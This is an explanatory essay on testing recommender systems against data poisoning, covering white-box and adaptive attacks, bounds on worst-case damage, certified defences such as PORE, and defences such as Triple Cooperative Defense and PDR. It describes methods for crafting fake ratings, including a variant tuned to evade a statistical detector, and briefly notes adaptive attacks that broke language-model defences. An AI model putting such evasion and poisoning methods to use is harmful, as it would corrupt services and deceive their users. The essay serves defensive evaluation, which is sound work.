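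A random seed, the starting number from which training generates its random choices, can protect a recommender as a key protects a message only if different seeds give different results. Seeds otherwise look more promising as secrets, because an operator can easily replace one and a list of recommended books is unlikely to reveal it. But if every seed leads to nearly the same recommendations, an attacker has no need to know which one the operator used. Shannon similarly says that a cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy at all.

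Seeds could also decide which accounts the model learns from. Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, and trains on a random half each night. The attacker can't predict which fake accounts will be selected, but on average the half contains 50 fake accounts out of 5,000, so the fake share is still 1%. Randomness would help only as part of a method that reduces the influence of each fake account, and such a method should work even when the attacker knows how it works.

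Private interaction data is a recommender's most valuable secret, but the operator can't replace its customers' histories after a leak. Attackers can also infer some of the data from the recommendations, as Fang and colleagues point out.

An attacker may not need every rating. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports an optimised attack that gave randomly chosen items a hit ratio of 0.0099 when the attacker had all the ratings and 0.0092 when it had 30% of them. Keeping 70% of the ratings private therefore reduced the hit ratio by only about 7%. The best of the simpler attacks reached 0.0069 with 30% of the ratings. Privacy can still help, since the attack in the 2020 study worked better as the attacker saw more ratings. The 2021 result also doesn't show how well an attacker with almost no ratings would do.

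Some account checks rely on proper secrets and others on hidden rules. The code that a site sends to a customer's phone is a proper secret, but it protects that customer's account from thieves and doesn't stop a publisher from registering accounts with its own phones. A hidden rule, such as one that flags any new account with more than 40 ratings on its first day, is easy to replace but also easy to discover. An attacker can open a few accounts, rate at different speeds and see which ones stay open.

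Other checks don't depend on secrecy. If a bookshop accepts ratings only from buyers and books cost $10 each, the publisher with 100 accounts and 30 ratings per account would need to spend $30,000, whether or not it had read the rule. Such a check limits the attacker's capability, so a white-box test should include it in full.

None of these candidates protects a recommender the way a secret key protects a cipher. One reason, according to Hall and colleagues, is that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from its data. A fully informed attacker of a recommender therefore has an advantage over Shannon's enemy, who still lacks the key. The defender has no equivalent secret and must rely on limits to what attackers can do and on training methods that reduce the effect of false data.

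White-box results should be read differently for recommenders than for ciphers. A good cipher can keep its messages secret from an enemy who knows the system, so a break is a clear failure. A large enough group of fake users can usually affect a recommender that learns from its users, so a useful test measures how much damage an attacker can do at each level of capability. The limit on fake accounts also has to be realistic. A tester who assumes the attacker has full knowledge but allows only ten accounts is still being optimistic about the attacker's capability.

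The argument for assuming full knowledge is strongest for the algorithm, which attackers can guess and operators can change only slowly. It is reasonable for the interaction data too, but weaker, because many sites keep most of their purchase and viewing records private. A poisoning attacker who already knows the algorithm and the data often gains little from also knowing the trained parameters.

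### Secrecy as an added layer

An operator can accept all of this and still keep its recommender secret. Hall and colleagues agree that hiding a system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker must first find out how it works. Kerckhoffs warned against relying on secrecy as the main protection. A bookshop that keeps its code private follows the principle if it also limits the influence of every account, rather than relying on nobody discovering its formula.

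Biggio and Roli list several ways to add secrecy. Operators can vary when and where they collect training data, use combinations of models that are hard to reverse-engineer, refuse access to the model or the data, and add randomness to the model's output so that attackers get unreliable feedback. In 2017 they considered it an open question how well randomness would stop an attacker from building a good surrogate model. Some defences that hid a classifier's gradient had already failed because attackers calculated the gradient of a surrogate instead.

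Recommenders have a further reason for secrecy that ciphers lack. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If a video site announced that finished views counted ten times as much as clicks, some producers would start paying for finished views. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because people know how it works. Testers can assume an attacker has full knowledge without publishing the recommender, which can make it less useful.

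Secrecy can also make a system less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions such as credit scoring, in which applicants change their behaviour to get a better result. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that results when a lender designs a rule to withstand gaming but hides it from applicants. Under a condition that the paper identifies, this price is positive and the lender does better to publish the rule. This is probably because a lender can plan more easily for how people will respond to a rule they can read than for how they will respond to their guesses about it.

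*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) extends the question to rules that change over time, where people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the theoretical limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1 / (1 − γ), where γ sets the weights on past rules. This is a factor of ten when γ is 0.9. These results are about people who adjust their own applications and may not carry over to sellers with fake accounts, but they show that a defender can't assume secrecy is harmless.

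An operator can treat secrecy as a layer of protection by testing the defence with and without it. Suppose a defence prevents 60% of the damage from a fully informed attacker and 80% of the damage from the same attack planned without the private ratings. If the ratings leaked, the operator would keep the 60% protection but lose the other 20 percentage points.

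## What a white-box test proves about the worst case

An attacker who knows everything about a recommender still has to work out which fake ratings would do the most damage. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a recommender of realistic size, so white-box attacks rely on approximations. A white-box test therefore measures the damage that one method did with full knowledge, which may be much less than the worst case, the most damage that any method could do.

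### More knowledge cannot lower the greatest possible damage

V(k) is the greatest damage that an attacker with knowledge k could do with a fixed capability, such as 100 fake accounts with 30 ratings each.

An attacker who knows nothing might happen to choose the most harmful ratings, so V(k) is defined as an average over all the recommenders that the attacker might be facing. In an invented example, a site is equally likely to use recommender A or recommender B, and a publisher is considering two sets of fake ratings. Set X would give the publisher's novel a hit ratio of 0.60 on A and 0.10 on B. Set Y would give it 0.20 on A and 0.40 on B. If the publisher doesn't know which recommender the site uses, the best choice is X, which averages 0.35 against 0.30 for Y. Knowing the recommender raises the average to 0.50, because the publisher can then use X on A and Y on B.

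V can't fall as knowledge grows, because an attacker can always ignore extra information. If k′ includes everything in k and something more, then

V(k) ≤ V(k′)

V is highest for an attacker with full knowledge. That attacker faces only one possible recommender, so V(full) involves no averaging and equals the worst case for that recommender.

The proof assumes that the operator doesn't react. An operator who discovers a leak might change the recommender's settings, and the attacker could then end up worse off than if they had never stolen them. The proof also doesn't show how much an attacker gains from extra knowledge. If X had been the better choice on both recommenders, the publisher would have gained nothing by learning which one the site used.

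### Attacks give lower bounds and proofs give upper bounds

To find V(full) by brute force, a tester would have to try every possible set of fake ratings. Even in the toy dataset that Tang and colleagues built in 2020, with 100 fake users who each click or don't click on 300 items, there are 2^30,000 possible sets, a number with 9,031 digits, and testing each one would require training a recommender.

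Testers run a handful of attacks instead. Each result proves that at least that much damage is possible, so the highest result is a lower bound on V(full). An upper bound requires a certificate, the kind of proof used in certified robustness, which also covers attacks nobody has thought of.

Suppose, in an invented example, that three white-box attacks give a target item hit ratios of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.45. A certificate shows that no attack with the same number of accounts can push the hit ratio above 0.80. Then

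0.45 ≤ V(full) ≤ 0.80

Without the certificate, the upper bound would be 1, the highest value a hit ratio can take. A fourth attack that reached 0.60 would narrow the range. If it reached 0.85, either the proof would contain a mistake or the attack would have exceeded the stated capability.

A tester can be sure which of two defences has the better worst case only if the upper bound for one lies below the lower bound for the other. Suppose one defence cuts the three hit ratios to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. Those attacks have become weaker, but the worst case for the defended recommender could still lie anywhere between 0.10 and 1. Now suppose the same attacks reach 0.30 against a rival defence that comes with a certificate of 0.40. The rival looks worse in the attack results, but only the rival has a guaranteed limit. Its worst case lies between 0.30 and 0.40, which falls inside the first defence's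 range, so the tester can't tell which worst case is better.

A successful white-box attack proves that someone with that capability could do that much harm, whereas a failed one may only have been badly designed. Researchers also keep finding better attacks. *IndirectAD* (2025) promotes its target item through a "trigger" item that links the target to the users the attacker wants to reach. This took fewer fake accounts than attacks that promote the target directly, so earlier results with few accounts had understated the danger.

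### Li and colleagues' search for harmful ratings

Poisoning combines two optimisation problems, an outer one for the attacker choosing fake data and an inner one for the recommender training on it. The 2016 method of Li and colleagues assumes full knowledge and handles the two in turn:

1. Give each fake account a random set of items and random ratings for them.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings.
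3. Calculate how much the damage would change if each fake rating were slightly higher. This set of numbers is the gradient.
4. Move every fake rating in the direction that increases the damage, and trim any that leave the permitted scale.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the ratings settle.

What counts as damage depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to degrade the service maximises the total squared change in predicted ratings, while one who wants to promote an item maximises the sum of its predicted ratings over all real users. Li and colleagues also combine the two objectives, and describe an attacker who wants to leave a "light trace" by promoting one item while changing the other predictions as little as possible.

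Step 3 is the difficult one, because the fake ratings affect predictions only through training. Li and colleagues use the fact that once training has finished, the model's numbers satisfy known equations. The idea is easiest to see when each embedding is a single number. If the users' numbers p_u stay fixed, training gives an item the number

q = Σ r_u p_u / (λ + Σ p_u²)

where the sums cover everyone who rated the item, real or fake, r_u is user u's rating, and λ is the penalty that keeps embeddings small. Raising fake user f's rating by one point therefore changes q by

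p_f / (λ + Σ p_u²)

The denominator grows with every rating the item receives. If λ and all the users' numbers are 1, the change is 1/6 for an item with 5 ratings and 1/501 for an item with 500. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to find where a fake rating will have the most effect.

The method takes shortcuts that can make it miss the worst case even when the attacker knows everything. It picks the items for each fake account at random and optimises only their ratings, although a different choice of items might do far more harm. It also computes the gradient as if the real users' embeddings were fixed, though they would shift when the items' embeddings change. Finally, gradient ascent leads to a local maximum, which may not be the most harmful attack possible.

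Li and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings from 138,000 users. The attack did more damage than fake accounts with random ratings, but it was easy to spot, because real people don't choose films at random. A paired t-test, which checks whether two sets of figures differ by more than chance would explain, distinguished the films that fake accounts rated from those that real users rated (p < 0.05).

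They therefore designed a variant that imitates normal users. It draws the fake ratings at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−Σ (r_fi − m_i)² / 2d_i² + βR)

Here r_fi is fake user f's rating of item i, m_i and d_i are the mean and standard deviation of the real ratings for that item, and R is the damage. The sum penalises ratings that real users would be unlikely to give. Raising β produces fake accounts that do more harm but are more conspicuous. At the end, each fake account keeps only its most extreme ratings, up to the permitted number.

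With β at 0.6, the t-test gave a p-value above 0.7, and the attack did slightly less damage than the plain version. The high p-value means only that this test found no clear difference. Another detector, such as one based on which films people rate together, might still have caught the accounts.

Imitation restricts the attacker to fake accounts that look normal, so it can't raise the worst case on a site with no detector. But on a site that removes suspicious accounts, an attack without imitation might achieve almost nothing. Which attack gives the better lower bound on the worst case depends on the recommender under test.

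### What a better gradient is worth

Tang and colleagues complain that earlier attacks left retraining out of the gradient. This is a little harsh on Li and colleagues, whose formula does include the immediate response of an item's embedding to a fake rating, but omits the later adjustments, in which item and user embeddings keep changing each other throughout training.

Tang and colleagues included that chain by recording every step of training and working backwards through the record, a technique called unrolling. At each step, they calculated how the fake data had changed the model's parameters and how that change carried through to the end. The attacker has to store a full copy of the parameters for each step, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. Tang and colleagues considered the full calculation impractical for a large model with a long training run.

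The experiment used artificial data with 900 normal users, 100 fake users and 300 items, and a matrix factorisation model trained for 100 steps. The attack adjusted the fake data 50 times, retraining the model after each adjustment. The target item reached an HR@10 of 0.568 when the attack unrolled all 100 training steps, but only 0.368 when it unrolled the last 5%. Both attackers had the same full knowledge and the same number of fake accounts, so the difference came entirely from how much of the training they unrolled. A tester who had run only the weaker attack would have set the lower bound on the worst case about a third too low. The stronger attack also barely changed how well the model recommended other items, so an operator would not have noticed it from a fall in accuracy.

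Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a small neural network that compresses each item's record of clicks and then reconstructs it. Unrolling many steps worked much better than unrolling none, but unrolling all 100, which gives the full gradient, did not produce the strongest attack. They suspect that small errors in the gradient helped the search escape poor solutions, as random noise often does in neural network training. An exact gradient gives the best direction for the next small step, but following it does not guarantee finding the best set of fake ratings.

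Other methods also trade accuracy for speed. The 2021 attack on deep-learning recommenders builds its fake accounts one at a time and never revises the earlier ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues object that this needs a separate training run for every account and can produce a poor combination of accounts. Their method, CoAttack, optimises all the fake accounts in a single run by minimising the sum of the attacker's loss and the ordinary training loss. This is much faster but still an approximation, because a real recommender trains only on the ordinary training loss.

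### When an attacker with more data did worse

In 2024, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested eight attacks while varying the share of the ratings that the attacker could see. The attacker knew that the recommender used matrix factorisation but did not know its parameters. The attacker trained its own copy of the model on the visible ratings and used that copy to plan the attack. The number of fake accounts was 3% of the number of real users.

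The table shows the HR@50 of randomly chosen target films on FilmTrust, a small dataset with 796 users. Their HR@50 was 0.2065 before any attack.

| Attack | 20% of data | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1165 | 0.1210 | 0.1350 | 0.1461 | 0.1431 |
| Random | 0.1596 | 0.1511 | 0.1491 | 0.1449 | 0.1564 |
| PGA (gradient method, after Li and colleagues) | 0.1106 | 0.1250 | 0.1453 | 0.1753 | 0.1817 |
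| AUSH (neural network that imitates real users) | 0.1473 | 0.1807 | 0.2944 | 0.3597 | 0.3668 |
| DL (one account at a time) | 0.3825 | 0.5187 | 0.5787 | 0.6001 | 0.5412 |
| TNA (aims at the most influential users) | 0.7299 | 0.6826 | 0.5736 | 0.6619 | 0.4762 |
| CoAttack | 0.5678 | 0.6443 | 0.7334 | 0.5646 | 0.7383 |
| GCoAttack (CoAttack planned against a defended model) | 0.8115 | 0.8578 | 0.8814 | 0.8818 | 0.8843 |

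TNA reached 0.7299 when the attacker had a fifth of the data and only 0.4762 when it had all of it. This is consistent with the proof that V can't fall as knowledge grows, because the table records the performance of particular methods, while V is the performance of the best possible one. An attacker with all the ratings could pick a fifth of them at random and run TNA on only those, which should again give about 0.73. On this evidence, V for an attacker with all the data is at least 0.73, and GCoAttack raises the lower bound to 0.88.

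The average, random and PGA attacks all lowered the target films' hit ratio, whatever share of the data the attacker had. A limit on fake accounts is a maximum, so an attacker can add none and keep the original hit ratio of 0.2065. Any promotion attack that ends up below that figure is therefore not the best available, and PGA ended up below it even with all the ratings and a gradient to follow.

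Wang, Wu and colleagues write that attacks tend to perform better as the attacker's knowledge increases. GCoAttack and AUSH follow that trend on FilmTrust, but other results don't. The full table has 48 rows, covering three datasets and two kinds of target item. In 14 of them, the attack did worse with all the data than with a fifth of it. Some of those drops are tiny and may be due to chance, but TNA's hit ratio for unpopular films on FilmTrust fell from 0.5126 to 0.0996.

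A better way to read such a table is to take the best result in each column, carrying forward the previous column's figure if it is higher. For randomly chosen films on the small MovieLens dataset, the best attack reached 0.3551 with 20% of the data, 0.5978 with 80% and 0.5925 with all of it. Since an attacker with all the data can do anything that one with 80% can, the lower bound for full data is 0.5978. The gap between 0.3551 and 0.5978 is still only a rough guide to the value of the extra data, because the true V could be well above either figure.

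### How a certificate works

The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes two routes to a certificate. One is to calculate the worst possible change to a model's input directly. Researchers have done this approximately for factorisation machines, a relative of matrix factorisation that can also use information such as a user's age. The calculation starts from a trained model, so it doesn't cover poisoning. The other route, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input and checks that the model's usual answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues consider this hard for recommenders because someone has either watched a film or not, so adding a small amount of noise makes no sense.

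In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues got round the difficulty by leaving users out at random. Their method can be used with any recommender algorithm:

1. Draw a random sample of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Have that recommender choose one item for each user in the sample. Each choice counts as a vote.
3. Repeat this many times. The main tests used 100,000 samples.
4. Show each user the ten items with the most votes.

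A small sample will often contain no fake accounts, and its votes are then the same as they would be without an attack. The *PORE* conference slides give an example with four real users and one fake one. When an ordinary recommender is trained on all five users, its recommendation for user 3 changes from item 1 to item 2. The slides then show four samples of two users each, three of which include user 3. The sample that pairs user 3 with the fake account votes for item 2, but the other two vote for item 1, so user 3 is still recommended item 1.

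The small MovieLens dataset has 943 users, and the standard sample size for it was 200. With one fake account in the data, the chance that a sample contains no fake accounts is 79%. It falls to 30% with five fake accounts and 9% with ten.

To turn this into a guarantee, Jia and colleagues assume the worst about every sample that contains a fake account, namely that the attacker controls all its votes. Suppose the aim is to guarantee that at least r of the ten recommendations are items the user really likes. The guarantee fails only if at least 11 − r other items overtake the liked item with the r-th most votes. With one vote per sample, the attacker has to divide its votes among those rivals. The guarantee holds if, for some number c between 1 and 11 − r,

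p_r > (P_c + W) / c

Here p_r is the number of clean votes for the r-th liked item, P_c is the combined number of clean votes for the c weakest of the 11 − r strongest rivals, and W is the number of votes the attacker controls, each divided by the number of possible clean samples. The right-hand side is the most votes that the weakest of those c rivals could have. If the liked item has more, the rivals can't all overtake it.

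The formula also shows that the protection runs out at eleven fake accounts. A sample votes only for the users in it, so no item can have a p_r above 200/943, or 0.212. W is 0.057 with one fake account, 0.48 with five and 2.03 with ten. With ten, the attacker could give ten rivals 0.203 each, so guaranteeing a user even one liked item requires nearly every clean sample containing that user to vote for the same item. With eleven, the attacker could give ten rivals 0.26 each, which is above the 0.212 limit, so no user has a guarantee. Eleven accounts are about 1.2% of the number of real users, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked the same dataset with 3%, or about 28 accounts.

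Smaller samples extend the guarantee to more fake accounts. With 50 users per sample and ten fake accounts in total, 58% of samples would contain no fake accounts. But each recommender would learn from only 50 people, so its recommendations would be less accurate.

Nobody can train a recommender on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues estimate the votes from the samples they draw and allow a margin for error. The chance that the guarantee is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%.

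### How much existing certificates guarantee

Voting had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. On the small MovieLens dataset, 33.3% of the recommendations from the item-based version of PORE were films that the researchers had held back from the user's record, against 33.1% for the ordinary item-based recommender. On the larger MovieLens dataset, with a million ratings, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. The accuracy that PORE guarantees is much lower than these figures.

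*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) introduced a successor to PORE that deletes whole users at random and also deletes some of the remaining users' ratings. A fake account does no harm to a recommender trained on what is left if either the account or all its ratings have gone. If p_n is the chance of deleting a user and p_e the chance of deleting a rating, the chance of removing every trace of ρ fake accounts with τ ratings each is

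(p_n + (1 − p_n) p_e^τ)^ρ

With p_n at 0.9, p_e at 0.8 and ten ratings per account, the chance is 91% for one fake account and 76% for three.

The study compared the two methods on the small MovieLens dataset with an item-based recommender. It held back 15% of each user's ratings for testing, compared with 25% in *PORE*, so fewer films could count as correct. The figures are the average number of correct recommendations in a list of ten, first as measured without an attack and then as guaranteed under attack.

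| Fake accounts | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PORE* | 2.03 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* | 2.09 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

With only three fake accounts, the guaranteed number falls by more than half under both methods. The newer method does better, but part of the improvement comes from assuming a weaker attacker. Its upper bound on the damage applies only if each fake account is limited to ten ratings, while PORE allows each one to rate all 1,682 films. The limit is sensible if the operator can enforce it, and Jia and colleagues had themselves suggested limiting the number of ratings.

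An attack may do less damage than a low guarantee allows for. The same 2023 study tested its method on a network of scientific papers, where the model had to predict each paper's topic. After an attack with 20 fake entries, one version of the model still classified 77.6% of papers correctly, and the certificate guaranteed 42.9%. Its worst-case accuracy therefore lay between the two. With other settings, the model scored 81.4% under the same attack but had a guarantee of zero, so the version with no guarantee would look better on the attack results alone.

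Researchers continue to work on certificates for other kinds of machine learning. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), for example, deals with backdoor attacks, in which false training data makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears.

A certificate has one clear advantage over an attack: it holds regardless of what the attacker knows. Jia and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but the proof covers every possible set of fake ratings, whether the attacker chose them with full knowledge or at random. The limit on the attacker's capability still matters a great deal, because a guarantee against five fake accounts does not extend to fifty.

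Jia and colleagues' calculation also starts from a table of ratings that contains no fake accounts, but operators rarely have such a table. If some existing accounts are already fake, the calculation counts them as genuine, and the certificate covers only the accounts that an attacker adds later.

The computation required is another obstacle. Training 100,000 recommenders is feasible for a dataset with 943 users, but on a MovieLens dataset with ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues cut the number to 1,000. Having fewer samples widens the margin for error, which weakens the guarantees.

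PORE covers attempts to make recommendations worse in general but does not limit the promotion of a chosen item, which is its most important gap for sellers' attacks. Suppose it guarantees that nine of a reader's ten recommendations will stay the same. The publisher needs only the tenth place, so if every reader had the same guarantee, its novel could in principle still reach a hit ratio of 1. The guarantee would rule out promotion only for readers whose whole list it protected. Jia and colleagues left to future work an upper bound on the number of users who could be shown a promoted item.

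## When the attacker knows the defence

Few defences have a certificate like PORE's, so the evidence for most of them comes from testing them against attacks. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the attacker planned for the defence or only for an undefended recommender.

### Knowing the model and knowing the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one that the tester builds after the defence is completely specified. The tester uses knowledge of how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the tester has to plan a new attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compare a final adaptive attack to the held-back data on which researchers score a finished model.

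An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. Suppose an attacker has full knowledge of an undefended matrix factorisation model, including every rating and embedding, and uses it to plan fake accounts. The site then trains on those accounts with a defence the attacker has never heard of. An attacker can also know only the defence. For example, a publisher who discovers a bookshop's limit on first-day ratings can get around it by rating more slowly, without knowing anything about the algorithm.

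In research on image classifiers, a white-box attacker usually knows the defence as well as the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacker lacks only the random numbers that the system draws when it runs. Recommender researchers more often plan an attack on an undefended copy of the model, then add the same fake accounts to the undefended and defended versions. This is convenient because one set of accounts gives both hit ratios for the robustness improvement (RI), but it means the attack is planned without taking the defence into account.

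### Broken defences in other fields

Naive tests have misled researchers many times. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. They defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had made harmful inputs harder for the usual attacks to find without eliminating them. The two they did not defeat were both forms of adversarial training.

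Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which turned out to give no extra robustness. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence, without considering how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

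The same has happened with newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking twelve well-known defences for language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-examined methods meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's training data, and found that fixed attacks had made them look better than they were. Simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

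These defences mostly protect models that have already been trained. A poisoning attack on a recommender takes longer to adapt to a defence, because the attacker has to retrain a model to see what each change does. But the mistake was in how the defences were tested, and recommender researchers can make it just as easily.

### Three models that label data for each other

Wang, Lian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense*, proposed a defence that adds ratings instead of removing suspicious ones:

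1. Train three matrix factorisation models for a few rounds on all the ratings, including any fake ones.
2. For each missing rating, have two of the models predict it, and convert each prediction to a value on the site's rating scale.
3. If the two values match, add that rating to the third model's training data.
4. Train the third model on the enlarged data. Do the same for each model in turn, and repeat until training ends.
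5. Use one of the three models to make recommendations.

The idea is that recommenders are easy to mislead because they have so little genuine data. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, so an attacker limited to adding 3% more can create about 181 fake accounts. If the target film has four genuine ratings, about 98% of its ratings are fake after the attack. If two models then agree on their predictions for half of the film's missing ratings, and training uses a fifth of those, the film gains about 600 predicted ratings, more than three times the number of fakes.

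The extra ratings help only if they are right. All three models start from the same poisoned data, so a strong attack might mislead two of them in the same way. Those two would then agree on false ratings and add them to the third model's training data.

The 2022 tests used five attacks (random, average, AUSH, PGA and TNA), none of which took the defence into account. Two years later, Wang, Wu and colleagues added the DL attack and two of their own, CoAttack and GCoAttack. In CoAttack, the attacker plans the fake accounts using an ordinary model, whereas in GCoAttack the attacker runs the defence as part of the attack. In each round of GCoAttack, the attacker's three models label data for one another, and the attacker then improves the fake accounts against the resulting models.

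GCoAttack's attacker knows the defence but has only 40% of the ratings and lacks the victim model's parameters. By most definitions this is a grey-box attacker, although many "white-box" attackers do not know the defence.

The table shows results on MovieLens-1M for films with fewer than five ratings. None of these films was in anyone's top 50 before the attacks, so RI is 1 − (defended hit ratio ÷ undefended hit ratio).

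| Attack | Planned against the defence? | HR@50, no defence | HR@50, with defence | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.7799 | 0.0258 | 0.97 |
| AUSH | No | 0.9805 | 0.0344 | 0.96 |
| PGA | No | 0.9515 | 0.0301 | 0.97 |
| TNA | No | 0.9489 | 0.0288 | 0.97 |
| DL | No | 0.9736 | 0.1444 | 0.85 |
| CoAttack | No | 0.9898 | 0.8046 | 0.19 |
| GCoAttack | Yes | 0.9978 | 0.8644 | 0.13 |

A tester who had stopped at TNA would have concluded that the defence prevents 97% of the damage. Against GCoAttack it prevented 13%.

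The table leaves out the average attack because its defended figure, 0.9304, is probably a misprint for 0.0304. Wang, Wu and colleagues write that the defence reduces the impact of attacks on unpopular items by over 82% on average. Across the three datasets, the mean RI is 84% with the lower figure and 80% with the higher one, so only the lower figure is consistent with that claim. The 82% average also obscures two attacks on MovieLens-1M that the defence barely weakened.

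### How much came from knowing the defence

Most of the difference between TNA and GCoAttack (last row) comes from a stronger attack rather than from knowing the defence. CoAttack does not know the defence and still reached 0.8046. RI falls by 0.84 from TNA to GCoAttack, and about 0.78 of that fall has already happened at CoAttack.

Without a defence, AUSH, DL and CoAttack all put the target films in the top 50 recommendations for 97% to 99% of users. These hit ratios were so close to the maximum that a tester could not see how much stronger CoAttack was until the attacks were run against a defence.

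CoAttack and GCoAttack use much the same method, so comparing them is the best available way to isolate the effect of planning against the defence. The next table compares them on all three datasets, with targets chosen either at random or from unpopular films. MovieLens-100K is the small MovieLens dataset, with 943 users.

| Dataset and targets | CoAttack, no defence | GCoAttack, no defence | CoAttack, with defence | GCoAttack, with defence |
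|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, random | 0.6443 | 0.8578 | 0.1693 | 0.1721 |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0.4429 | 0.7263 | 0.0122 | 0.0362 |
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.4280 | 0.5008 | 0.0981 | 0.1026 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0.8976 | 0.9874 | 0.0012 | 0.0069 |
| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.2478 | 0.3002 | 0.3588 | 0.3662 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0.9898 | 0.9978 | 0.8046 | 0.8644 |

Under the defence, GCoAttack did better than CoAttack in all six cases, but only by 0.003 to 0.06. Oddly, in five of the six cases its lead over CoAttack was larger on the recommender with no defence. On FilmTrust's random films, for example, the lead was 0.21 without the defence and 0.003 with it. Planning against a defended model seems to have improved the attack in general, more than it helped the attack exploit a particular weakness of this defence.

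The defence also did very well on the smaller datasets. On MovieLens-100K, it held GCoAttack to 0.0069 for unpopular films, an RI of 0.99. One possible reason is that Wang, Wu and colleagues used all the agreed ratings on the two small datasets but, to save time, only a random fifth on MovieLens-1M. Robustness generally improved as they added more. Dataset size and the share of added ratings changed together, so we can't tell from these results which mattered.

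For random films on MovieLens-1M, the defence made both attacks more successful. CoAttack's hit ratio rose from 0.2478 to 0.3588 and GCoAttack's from 0.3002 to 0.3662, which gives RIs of about −0.45 and −0.22. One would expect this if the attacks had misled two models in the same way and the defence had then passed their mistakes to the third, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

The paper's table of defence results contains several errors, so its table of attack results is a better source of undefended figures for recomputing these values. For random films on MovieLens-1M, six of the undefended figures in the defence table are for an attacker with 20% of the data instead of 40%. In the FilmTrust row, several figures are shifted one column to the right, so TNA's hit ratio appears to rise from 0.1250 to 0.5125 with the defence on. The correct undefended figure is 0.6826, so the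 defence helped, with an RI of about 0.36.

The corrected result of 0.5125 is about three times what GCoAttack achieved against the same defence on the same films, although GCoAttack was designed to overcome that defence and the other attack used no knowledge of it. The worst case for the defended recommender on FilmTrust is therefore at least 0.5125. A tester who had run only GCoAttack would have put the lower bound at 0.1721.

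Triple Cooperative Defense may still be worth using for an operator, even if a strong attack can get past it, because it stops weaker attacks and also improves ordinary accuracy. On MovieLens-1M under GCoAttack, 12.0% of users had their held-back film in their top 50 with the defence, compared with 9.4% without it.

### A detector inside the recommender

GraphRfi, a second defence, shows the same pattern. It is a graph-based recommender with a built-in fraud detector, which estimates how likely each user is to be genuine and gives suspicious users less weight in training. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, cited Kerckhoffs's principle and gave their attacker access to all the data and the algorithm. Their attack, MetaC, promoted its targets more than the other attacks they tried against GraphRfi did.

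They then traced the failure to the detector's training. GraphRfi learns from labels that mark users as fake or normal, and an operator will label some fake users as normal by mistake. As training continued, the detector scored those users as less and less likely to be fake, until their scores almost matched those of real users. Their replacement, PDR, treats the labels as uncertain and revises them during training.

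Lai and colleagues also fitted PDR to matrix factorisation and tested it against MetaC and PoisonT, another name for the DL attack. On Amazon film and television reviews, with fake accounts equal to 1% of users, the targets' HR@10 was 0.183 before any attack. PoisonT raised it to 0.352 without a defence and to 0.200 with PDR, an RI of 0.90. MetaC raised it to 0.606 without a defence and to 0.539 with PDR, an RI of 0.16. Lai and colleagues had planned MetaC on an undefended matrix factorisation model, so here too the fall in RI came from a stronger attack rather than from knowledge of the defence.

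On Yelp reviews of Chicago restaurants and hotels, PDR's RI was higher against MetaC (0.80) than against PoisonT (0.57). But the targets' hit ratio under the defence was also higher with MetaC (0.309) than with PoisonT (0.252), because MetaC did much more damage without the defence. RI compares each attack's defended result with its undefended one, so an operator also needs the defended hit ratio to know how much harm remains.

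The paper does not describe a version of MetaC designed against PDR. Under Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's definition, PDR is a new defence and still needs an adaptive test. Its results also assume that the operator has already correctly identified 30% of the fake accounts.

### Detectors that the attacker may or may not expect

Most detectors work separately from the recommender and remove accounts before training. In some tests, the detector was trained on examples of the attack it had to catch. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* describes a separate detector for each attack, trained on 800 fake users generated by that attack and 800 normal users. Real operators seldom have such examples. The study's own attack still promoted its targets after the detector had removed the accounts it caught, which is stronger evidence against the detector than the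 same result with an unfamiliar attack would be.

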